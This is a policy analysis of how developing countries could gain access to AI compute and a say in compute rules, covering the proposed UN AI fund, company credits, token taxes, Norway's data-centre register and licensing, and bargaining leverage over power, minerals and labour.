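*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes four tests of whether an arrangement treats the Global South fairly, covering benefits, costs, a say in standards, and capacity building. The table lists questions about compute for each test.

| Test | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Who gets the chip-hours, and who owns what they produce? | Most of the money returns to the donor's own companies |
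| Costs | Who pays for power, staff and replacement as well as chips? | The pledge covers only the purchase |
| Voice in standards | Who sets the conditions, and can recipients change them? | Recipients see the rules after donors have agreed them |
| Capacity building | What could the country still do if the funding stopped? | Nobody local can run the machines |

Effoduh and colleagues argue that rich countries have a duty to close the gap, so help with AI isn't charity. They rely on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits states to international cooperation and recognises everyone's right to share in the benefits of science. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, so the argument is legally weakest against the country with most of the world's AI compute. The tests are useful whether or not a donor accepts the duty.

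### What a $10 million pledge buys

At a UN internet forum in June 2025, a Canadian official announced a $10 million commitment with Britain to develop an "equal compute network", according to Digital Watch's record, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025).

Suppose $2 million of this pays for staff, storage and training, and the other $8 million rents H100s for three years at the going rate of $2.74 per chip-hour. That buys 8,000,000 ÷ 2.74 = 2.92 million chip-hours, or about 973,000 a year. If each researcher got about 1,900 chip-hours a year, as in the Cape Town example, the pledge would serve about 510 researchers.

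The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chip-hours a year | Researchers served |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 973,000 | 510 |
| The pledge is in Canadian dollars | 695,000 | 370 |
| The programme pays Google's list price of $11.06 an hour | 241,000 | 130 |
| Each researcher only fine-tunes one small model a year (330 hours) | 973,000 | 2,900 |

After three years, the programme would need about $3.3 million a year in further funding to continue. An adviser should also check whether the money is new. The same two countries fund the African Compute Initiative in Cape Town, and that grant may well be part of this pledge, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

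### The UN's proposed fund

The idea of a global fund for AI comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented a design for the fund in July 2025, in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

The design sorts countries into five tiers. The bottom tier is "AI nascent" countries, which have unreliable power and internet connections, few experts and usually no AI strategy. The top tier is countries that develop large models. The fund would spend $1–3 billion over two to four years, mainly to move a group of countries out of the bottom tier. Each country would get a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, with a national strategy for using them. For compute, the preferred option is a small local facility supplemented by cloud services.

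Donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipients, would sit on the steering committee, but the design doesn't specify how many votes recipients would have. Independent panels would assess the projects, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. It would close once it had met its goals, by which time the countries should be better able to attract development loans. This is a good plan for what happens when funding ends, provided that lenders then appear.

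The fund's weakness is its financing. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he was still preparing recommendations for the fund in July. The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, nine months after he set the target and five weeks before he was due to leave office, according to allAfrica (2026). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the UN's digital commitments, nevertheless marks the financing milestone as completed, because the milestone was to submit a report.

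If donors did provide $3 billion and the fund spent a fifth of it on H100 time over four years, it could rent about 6,250 chips continuously, enough to give nearly 29,000 researchers 1,900 hours each per year. Those chips are only about 0.014% of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, and even the whole $3 billion would rent only 0.07%. The fund could help researchers in the poorest countries a great deal, but it would hardly change how the world's compute is distributed.

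The UN design suggests several ways to raise the money. One is for technology companies to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. The design cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But in France that charge is a tax that airlines have to collect, while technology companies could stop donating at any time.

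Another option is to copy vaccine bonds. Donor governments promise payments over 10–20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those promises, so the money is available at once. This suits power lines and fibre, which last for decades, but not chips, which would be replaced long before donors finished paying for them. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spent an equal amount on AI. But a country that owes $5 million a year for ten years would save $5 million each year, rather than getting $50 million upfront to buy a cluster.

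The UN takes the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for an AI fund. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, releasing money as countries meet agreed targets. Even so, it raised only $11.4 billion of the $18 billion it sought at its pledging summit in November 2025, and the United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). An AI fund would ask many of the same governments for money, without a track record.

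Some smaller parts of the UN's work already exist. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will exchange training and expertise. The UN also has a Digital Cooperation Fund, whose annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists five participating UN organisations. A ministry could ask the fund now whether it would pay for computing time.

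### China, donors and company credits

China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Membership alone doesn't give a country any chips, so a government considering it should ask how many chip-hours it would get, at what price and under whose data law.

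The conditions may also come from two governments, because American export rules affect both Huawei's chips and any Nvidia chips a Chinese company wants to install abroad. China's open-weight models avoid much of this difficulty, and any country can download them without joining an organisation.

Donors have announced much larger sums than China's organisation or the UN fund has. In early 2025, an AI summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. A few months later, the UN's financing report warned that several such announcements did not clearly identify who would pay. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the schemes announced by then.

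Companies can also give compute credits. The UN design includes a service that would match these credits with countries that want them. Companies would provide computing at cost or below the market price, and in return gain access to new markets and skilled workers. The service is still only an idea. Hyperscalers already give credits directly, but many go unused.

Credits can also be worth far less than their face value. At Google's list price, $1 million of credits buys about 90,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $250,000 at the going rate. A government should ask for pledges in chip-hours on a named chip, and ask whether users can move their data and software elsewhere when the credits run out. *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries (LMICs)* (T20 South Africa, 2025), a brief for the G20's network of think tanks, lists dependence on one vendor, duplication and short-term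 thinking among the risks of uncoordinated aid. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) plans finance for compute, data and algorithms together, which would make a country less likely to get credits it can't use.

The Brazilian moderator of the 2025 forum panel proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. One group would collect the money and account for it, a second would decide what to buy, and a third how to share what was bought. A Canadian official on the panel thought countries acting together would have more bargaining power.

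Countries that buy compute jointly would have some bargaining power, but probably much less than Gavi, which the moderator credited with over a third of the world's yearly vaccine purchases. The UN fund's entire $3 billion would be a tiny order in the chip market. OpenAI's representative also said that compute is scarce for everyone, so sellers have little reason to offer a discount. A joint buyer with competent staff could still get small countries the going rate instead of the list price, which would be the main gain.

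### Shared facilities and a coalition of democracies

Sastry and colleagues list two ways states could use compute to spread the benefits of AI. Governments could redistribute AI development and deployment across countries or build a joint "AI megaproject". Sastry and colleagues offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

States can buy machines together, as Europe's shared supercomputers show, but influence is harder to share. At New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a country that contributed $10 million to a joint site would be entitled to about 200 H100s, roughly what it could install at home for the same money. It would gain more by joining only if the partners gave each country a vote regardless of its contribution, or let it use the models they trained together. The largest contributors have an obvious reason to resist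 that voting rule, and the host could still cut off the other countries.

The Carnegie Endowment's plan aims instead to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Coalition members would pool their sites, power, finance and parts of the supply chain. Investors would provide most of the money. America's biggest technology companies alone expected to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, none of it promised to poorer countries. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the UN's $3 billion target in less than two days.

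A lower-income democracy could still benefit if it can connect data centres to the grid quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million. A country with spare power and fast permits could therefore bargain for a share of the computing time, though a country with neither would have little to offer. A prospective member should also ask how strictly the coalition would apply the word "democracy", since the United Arab Emirates shares the top of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ranking of places to build.

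### Taxes on AI use

A government could also raise its own money for compute by taxing AI. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three researchers at Oxford, propose that economists and AI researchers study a "token tax", a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. If the tax is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company pays ten cents to the government of the country where the customer is. The tax would apply to final consumers and exempt businesses that buy inference to make something else. Small AI companies would also be exempt.

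The country can levy the tax without having chips or an AI company of its own, and its legislature decides how to spend the money. If 100,000 people pay $10 a month for a chatbot, they spend $12 million a year, and a 10% tax raises $1.2 million. At $2.74 an hour, that buys about 438,000 chip-hours, enough for 230 researchers. The tax would raise nothing from people who use free versions.

Some of the cost would probably fall on local users. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that companies may raise prices and that people who can barely afford AI may stop using it. The tax could also be heavier for speakers of some languages, because models split the same sentence into more tokens in those languages. The researchers suggest separate rates to correct this.

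Collecting the tax is difficult too. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, so Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the count. If that failed, the government would base the tax on average use of that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods have unsolved technical problems. A poor country would also depend on checks by a foreign cloud company over which it has little legal power.

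A simpler version would tax the customer's bill, as Kenya and South Africa already do through value-added tax on foreign digital services. Payment records would be enough to calculate the tax, except where a company sells AI as part of a larger package. Firms could still avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own chips, though a government that wants more local compute might accept this.

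The largest risk is retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and it could do the same over this tax. Irwin and colleagues recommend that willing countries adopt the tax together. They cite the European Union's success in regulating technology companies despite American opposition, but a group of small markets would find it harder to withstand a dispute over the tax than to agree on it.

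### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Benefits | Costs | Voice in standards | Capacity building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | Go first to the least-equipped countries | Donors pay voluntarily | Recipients sit on the committee | Central to the design |
| Company credits | Go to whoever can use them | The company pays until they run out | The company sets the terms | Weak without training |
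| Joint megaproject | Depend on the partners' agreement | Partners share them | Depends on voting rules | Strongest in the host country |
| Coalition of democracies | Go mainly to countries that can build quickly | Mostly private investors | Members only | Depends on local hiring and operators |
| Token tax | Stay with the taxing country | Companies and local users share them | The country's own legislature decides | Depends on how it spends the money |

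China's organisation is not included here because a list of signatories is not enough to judge it. Of the other proposals, those that give recipients the most say have raised no money yet, and the companies and investors that have money set most of the terms themselves. A small grant that recipients help manage, like the one in Cape Town, may therefore be more valuable than its size suggests.

### Does wider access make dangerous uses harder to stop?

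If hundreds of operators in a hundred countries each have large clusters, a developer that one country refuses can try another, and more governments have to know who is using the clusters. That can be hard in practice, as Malaysia's trouble finding out who imports advanced chips shows.

But most of the proposals above involve too few chips for a frontier training run. The Cape Town grant would buy about 80 H100s, which would need almost ten years to reach the EU's threshold at 40% of their rated speed. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from controls.

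Small clusters carry some risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute, and someone could cheaply fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. But such a person can already rent chips commercially, so a university cluster that identifies its users and reviews their projects adds little danger. The conflict between wider access and safety is much more serious for data centres with tens of thousands of chips, which few of the poorest countries are seeking.

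Keeping compute concentrated has dangers as well. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and people. Some access also makes AI safer. In a brief published the day before, the UN's scientific panel on AI recommended that countries test models in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles than in widely used ones. Local researchers can find these faults only if they have the models and some computing time.

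### Access to models in place of chips

A country could get access to AI models without getting chips. At the 2025 forum, OpenAI's representative suggested offering AI through services such as WhatsApp in places with poor connections. This is cheap and quick, and the company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe.

Recipients object to that same control because a company or its government can also withdraw a model for other reasons, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that countries increasingly need compute within their borders to keep their autonomy over standards and safeguards. The panel also warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026).

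The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have some control. At the November summit she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A contract could let Barbados switch off a service it had bought, but it would not stop an agent run by a customer in another country, so making the company pay for such a hack needs a law or an international agreement.

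### Compute with conditions

Donors could instead supply chips or computing time and limit how people use them. They might require operators to know their users, report very large jobs and refuse transfers to embargoed buyers. A sensible rule would exempt ordinary research. If operators had to review only jobs above 10^23 operations, a researcher could use about 69,000 H100-hours on one job without review. The larger fine-tuning job described earlier, on a 70-billion-parameter model, takes about 29,000.

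Recipients may reasonably object if the donor exempts its own companies from a condition, as the American rule of November 2026 does in Malaysia and Brazil. They may also fear that reports on large computing jobs will reveal valuable research, or that the donor will keep the power to disable the chips. A good test of a condition is whether the donor accepts it at home. If the donor doesn't, the recipient can ask for the same exemption or for an independent body to receive the reports.

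The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) combines safety with access. Countries would agree on a common way to evaluate frontier models, and a separate framework would widen access and technical capacity. If the safety duties begin at once and the access comes later, a country with little compute will have given up its bargaining power before it receives anything. It should ask for both in the same agreement, with dates for each.

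### Shared benefits without shared hardware

The safest option for a government worried about misuse is to share the gains from AI and keep the chips where they are, so that nobody has to monitor new data centres. Companies could donate part of their revenue, governments could fund cheap AI services for clinics and schools, or poorer countries could collect a token tax.

This option does least for capacity building. The UN's financing report warns that countries without AI capacity risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. Effoduh and colleagues would also object to making a poor country's share depend on a rich one's generosity. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests including AI technology and services in existing trade agreements. That could give recipients a legal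 claim to what they were promised, though they would probably have to give something in return.

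## Gaining a say in the rules on compute

A government with few chips can still regulate the data centres on its soil, use what foreign companies want from it as leverage, and argue its case in international forums. Domestic regulation has worked best so far, at least where companies are queuing for electricity. Governments that bargained with companies have mostly won vague promises. Developing countries gained seats in international forums in 2026 but no control over who gets chips.

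### What a register of data centres can find out

Norway's data centre register has been in force since January 2025 under the digitalisation ministry's regulation *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024). Every commercial operator must register with the communications authority, Nkom, before it starts work. A company that runs a data centre only for itself must register if it subscribes to more than 0.5 megawatts of electrical capacity, enough for about 400 H100 chips. Operators may start as soon as they have sent the form, so the state gets information about them but cannot use registration to block them.

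Operators must supply 11 items, including the site's location, the services on offer, the public bodies among their customers, the power they subscribe to and the share of it used to mine cryptocurrency. They don't have to say how many AI chips they have or whether anyone trains models there. The only details they must give about workloads are the services on offer and the cryptocurrency share, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe the duty as covering workloads.

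*Datasenternæringen i Norge*, by the Norwegian research foundation Fafo, counts 115 registered data centres and 61 commercial operators in August 2026. Its list of the largest sites, compiled from Norway's data centre register and grid data, shows that cryptocurrency mining takes a third of the power at the biggest site and over 90% at several others. The government now expects to refuse licences to mining sites. A ministry that copies the register for compute policy should add the number and model of each operator's AI chips.

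Norway's regulator, Nkom, can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and fine a company up to 5% of its turnover. In a crisis, it can order operators to run their services with staff and technology in Norway. A foreign cloud company may be unable to do this if its site depends on systems at headquarters, so Nkom should test it beforehand. Operators must join emergency exercises when Nkom asks. A country with a small civil service could start as Nkom did in autumn 2025, when it checked the documents of 17 operators, according to its *Tilsynsrapport kartleggingstilsyn datasenter 2025*.

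Norway also plans to make operators keep up-to-date records of their customers' names and contact details and, under certain conditions, share them with the police and security services. According to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, this is because foreign states have posed as legitimate businesses to rent servers in the country and attack targets from there. American export rules already require hosts of advanced chips to know their customers' parent companies, so a similar national duty would add little work for them.

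### Conditions on permits and power

Until recently, Norway's government wanted only a register of data centres. In August 2026 the digitalisation minister rejected a licensing scheme because it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, according to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland already had stricter requirements. Torgeir Micaelsen became minister in September, and on 9 November the government announced that it aimed to introduce licences, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026). Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026) reported that Statnett, the state grid operator, is pausing new reservations of grid capacity for data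 centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest.

The government changed its mind because Norway was running out of electricity. Data centres use about 800 megawatts today, have reserved another 4,200 and have applied for 9,100 more, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). The reservations and applications together exceed half of Norway's peak demand of about 25,000 megawatts. With that many applicants, the government can turn some away. But the pause comes late, because the existing reservations alone would let the industry grow to about six times its present size. Many of those sites may never open, since the people in the industry whom Fafo interviewed expect companies to build only about a third of the capacity they have asked for.

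Norway wants to give priority to "socially useful" data centres, a term that Denmark has defined in law. Micaelsen said most people would include a site that runs health records or the tax system and exclude one that mines cryptocurrency, but it was hard to draw the line between them. A large site that sells AI computing to foreign companies falls between the two. A country short of compute could make the test more precise by asking how many chip-hours a year the applicant will reserve for local users, at what price and for how long.

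On 3 December, five Norwegian parties agreed to study a permit scheme and a fee on large power reservations that companies leave unused (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). Parliament has provisionally scheduled the matter for 11 December. The fee would suit poorer countries too, because a developer that reserves power and never builds can keep serious applicants waiting for years.

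Few developing countries have Norway's cheap hydropower or its many interested investors, and one that sets strict terms alone may lose a data centre to a neighbour. Common conditions across a region would reduce this risk. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy could be a starting point, since it lists electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies among the risks of AI (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). The strategy is not binding, but Okolo and Raji see it as a foundation for a binding regional instrument.

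### Rules on the models that run locally

A government could also decide which AI systems may run on chips in its territory. Kenya considered something similar in a 2023 bill that would have set licensing requirements for AI and robotics, though critics found it narrow and hard to enforce, according to Okolo and Raji.

Suppose Kenya required every model that serves the public from a Kenyan data centre to pass a safety test in Swahili. The law would have to define which models it covers and name a body to test them. Data-centre operators would have to check that customers run only approved versions, and inspectors would need access to the records. Operators often can't see what software a customer runs on rented machines, so they might have to rely on customers' signed declarations.

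A company could avoid all this by serving Kenyans from abroad. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a server 3,000 kilometres away adds roughly 30 milliseconds to a round trip. Users wouldn't notice that delay in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The Kenyan data centre would lose a customer, and Kenyans would keep using the untested model.

A rule requiring tested models works better if it applies to the service, wherever the chips are. Kenya could require its ministries, banks and hospitals to use only tested models, because it controls what its ministries buy and already licenses banks and hospitals. This requirement would have much less effect on people who use a free chatbot at home. Data localisation stops the data it covers from being processed abroad, but it also prevents users from using that data with any model that no local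 data centre offers.

Governments can most easily impose conditions on public compute, because users who leave lose their subsidised time. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, propose that countries such as India require users of state supercomputers to report large training runs in detail. Users would have to pause a run if the model shows significant capabilities and signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Private supercomputer operators would also monitor and report large runs, and perhaps check their customers' identities. The researchers suggest random inspections of foreign AI companies that rent space in local data centres, and high fines for those that fail to report. They concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control those companies.

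### Bargaining with power, land, minerals, labour and markets

A host country can also ask for something in return for power and land, such as computing time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, which gives a rough idea of what speed is worth. If a country could connect such a site a year sooner than its rivals, it might ask for 2% of the computing time. The site would hold about 80,000 H100s, so the country's share would be 1,600. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that share would be worth about $38 million a year, or $154 million over four years, and the company would still gain much more than it gave up.

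But if three neighbouring countries can connect the site just as fast, the company can go to whichever asks for the least. The neighbours could agree on a minimum share, but each would be tempted to secretly accept less. They could make cheating harder by publishing their contracts.

Actual promises tend to be vaguer than 2%. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data centre in Norway, it said that it and its partners "will also work to provide priority access to Norway's AI ecosystem", and it offered surplus capacity to users across the Nordic countries, Britain and northern Europe. The passage quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives no number of chip-hours. Norway received this vague promise even though it is rich and had plenty of interested investors, so a poorer host should not expect a firm commitment unless it writes one into the permit.

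Minerals look like a stronger source of leverage, but so far China has been the main country to use them this way. To have leverage, an exporter needs a large share of the world's supply, and its buyers must have few stocks or substitutes. The mineral must also matter to AI hardware. If nine-tenths of it goes into car batteries, halting exports would hurt carmakers long before it hurt Nvidia. Buyers are also organising, for example through Pax Silica, which the United States launched. At the launch, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, compared compute and its minerals to the oil and steel of the last century.

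Supplying labour for AI training gives governments only limited leverage over developers. Developers often refine their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Abungu and colleagues note that some developing countries are attractive places for this work, and argue that their governments could use that position to make AI safer. But Yew and colleagues report that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, once cut off whole countries from its platform overnight without explanation. It paid annotators $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, a South Indian language. India might have some influence over Telugu work, since few people elsewhere could do it, but a company that dislikes India's terms can neglect the language.

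Small countries can offer access to their markets jointly. The *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda wrote for a forum of 108 countries, recommends that small states combine their demand and talent, but it does not commit them to buying anything together. Malaysia's attempt to build a common ASEAN position on the American chip rule in December is a more direct test of this approach, because several members face the same licence requirement. It has not yet produced a joint position.

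### Testing the comparison with oil

People who hope for joint bargaining often draw on the history of oil. Yew and colleagues make the fullest comparison, although they do not propose a cartel. They study how companies sell "sovereign AI", comparing Nvidia's blog posts tagged "sovereign" from 2019 to 2025, and material from other cloud and model companies, with histories of American and British oil companies in the Middle East. The oil companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights to land in return for payments to the government. Aramco, then American-owned, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to modernise the country, much as Nvidia now does with its national AI projects.

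Oil-producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after they won formal control of their oil. From the 1970s, new contracts replaced the old concessions and governments nationalised production. But foreign companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. In the same way, a government could own a compute cluster that its engineers can run only with one supplier's tools.

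Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much technology a project transfers. They borrow the idea from Aramco, which after its nationalisation began scoring suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, what they paid Saudis and how much research they did in the kingdom. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, but that number alone doesn't show how many of them could work with another company's chips. Using Nvidia's NeMo software in production requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per GPU a year. For a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that comes to $4.5 million a year, which would add nearly 30% to the $15.7 million yearly cost of the example cluster described earlier.

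The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty calculations. This turned a political question into an accounting question that the company's own experts understood best. A promise of "surplus" compute carries the same risk if the company decides what counts as surplus. A government should ask for a fixed number of chip-hours and access to the usage records.

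The comparison with oil producers fails because the countries hosting AI companies don't hold the scarce resource. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy something under the host's soil, whereas AI companies present themselves as suppliers of something any country can have. They reply that the companies may still extract power, labour and data from their hosts. That is a fair argument for better contracts, but it doesn't give the hosts an oil producer's bargaining power. When oil producers coordinated their output in 1973, they controlled a fuel that importers burned every day. In the chip trade, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands are closest to that position, and countries with few chips are the importers.

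A host government probably has the most bargaining power just before it grants the permit or the power connection, so it should settle the terms then. Governments with oil could demand better terms after a company had sunk its money into wells and pipelines, because an oil field stays where it is. Chips, by contrast, soon go out of date and can move to another country if export rules allow.

Data is a possible exception, since every country has some of its own. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and governments later used the principle to challenge oil concessions. Yew and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to data by naming it as an asset in contracts and tracing what companies use it for. This could help with new collections such as health records, but it can't do much about text that developers have already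 copied from the internet. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips countries would need to process their data at home, also says they should not export it and buy it back as AI.

### Who sits in the forums

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General proposed and the General Assembly appointed for three years from February 2026. They include experts from Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, South Africa, Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. The United Nations recorded a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States has authority over most of the world's AI chips, but it could not block the appointments.

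The panel writes reports and briefs but has no power to make rules. It gives smaller countries an assessment they could not afford to produce themselves, and a delegate can quote the panel's finding that countries increasingly need compute within their borders.

The panel's findings inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That account reports no commitment to supply chips or relax export controls. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that a panel member, Song Haitao of the Shanghai AI research institute, told the meeting that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. He recommended open-source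 AI and praised China's training programmes, which suits China's interests, but the lack of capacity is real. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

The G20 is more exclusive. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa are members, and African countries also share a seat through the African Union, but countries such as Nepal and Jamaica have none. A 2024 policy brief to the G20 recommended open compute and a ban on remote control of hardware. The ban would protect buyers from a foreign government that wanted to switch off their chips, but it would also rule out some of the hardware safeguards that researchers have proposed for enforcing safety rules. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could block either proposal. A ministry can at least ask a supplier to disclose in the purchase contract whether anyone can disable the chips remotely.

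The host of an AI summit has a large say over its agenda. When India hosted in February 2026, it put access to AI before world leaders, and Guterres used the occasion to set his target for a global fund. Countries may find it harder to agree on anything at later summits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing split between the two countries with the most compute. Their rivalry can help a small state if both want its support, but it can also force the state to choose a supplier.

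Officials in Washington have the most direct power to change compute rules, and they can still amend the remote-access rule in response to public comments. Malaysia or Brazil might gain more from submitting a well-documented comment than from giving another speech at the UN.

### Can bystanders shape the outcome?

Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that developing countries can play more than a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They wrote that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil would matter if developers trained powerful models there, if people there supplied feedback for training, or if local developers fine-tuned powerful open-weight models into dangerous ones. They added that developing countries have often shaped international rules.

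Their argument about location has partly held up. They expected leading companies to train more models far from home, but the American share of new compute was still rising in 2026. Their evidence on Indian supercomputers showed more ambition than capacity to train frontier models, since the best machine ranked 75th in the world. However, Malaysia's data centres became important enough for the United States to write rules about them, and enforcing those rules depends partly on Malaysian officials. Countries that host chips can therefore matter a good deal, though this doesn't help most of the Compute Desert, which has no such data centres to inspect.

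Abungu and colleagues use analogies to argue that developing countries could influence international rules on compute. In climate talks, developing countries argued that a low-carbon transition would hold back their growth, and in disputes over intellectual property, they argued that public health should come before patents. Both arguments affected international rules. But those negotiations needed many governments' agreement, whereas the United States can change an export licence on its own. The analogy would be stronger for a future treaty on AI safety, which would need countries that host data centres to join. Abungu and colleagues also warn that developing countries might come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development and use their influence to resist limits on it.

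Okolo and Raji are more concerned with who takes part in making the rules. They write about the "Global Majority", their term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. Frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act spread around the world although most of these countries had no part in writing them. The companies and governments with the most resources then shape the next set of rules, which helps them keep their lead. Okolo and Raji propose redistributing resources, meaningful participation, and more capacity for AI research and policymaking, among other remedies.

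Events in 2026 suggest that participation alone changes little. Developing countries had seats on the UN panel and at the Dialogue but no vote on the American chip rule. Staff and expertise would still help, because a government needs people who can work out which of its data centres a 12-million-TPP threshold covers. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and a strategy can be the first reason a ministry hires such people.

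A Fudan University report forecasts that developing countries will coordinate loosely on single issues instead of forming a bloc. The vote on the UN panel fits that forecast. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, regretted the call for a vote. Yet among the group's members, Paraguay voted no and Tunisia abstained.

The members also want different things from compute policy. The Gulf states can buy chips through bilateral deals, Malaysia wants its data-centre boom to continue, and Chad needs electricity first, so they would struggle to agree on a common programme. But the five countries named in the November chip rule share a specific grievance and could act on it together without agreeing on anything else.
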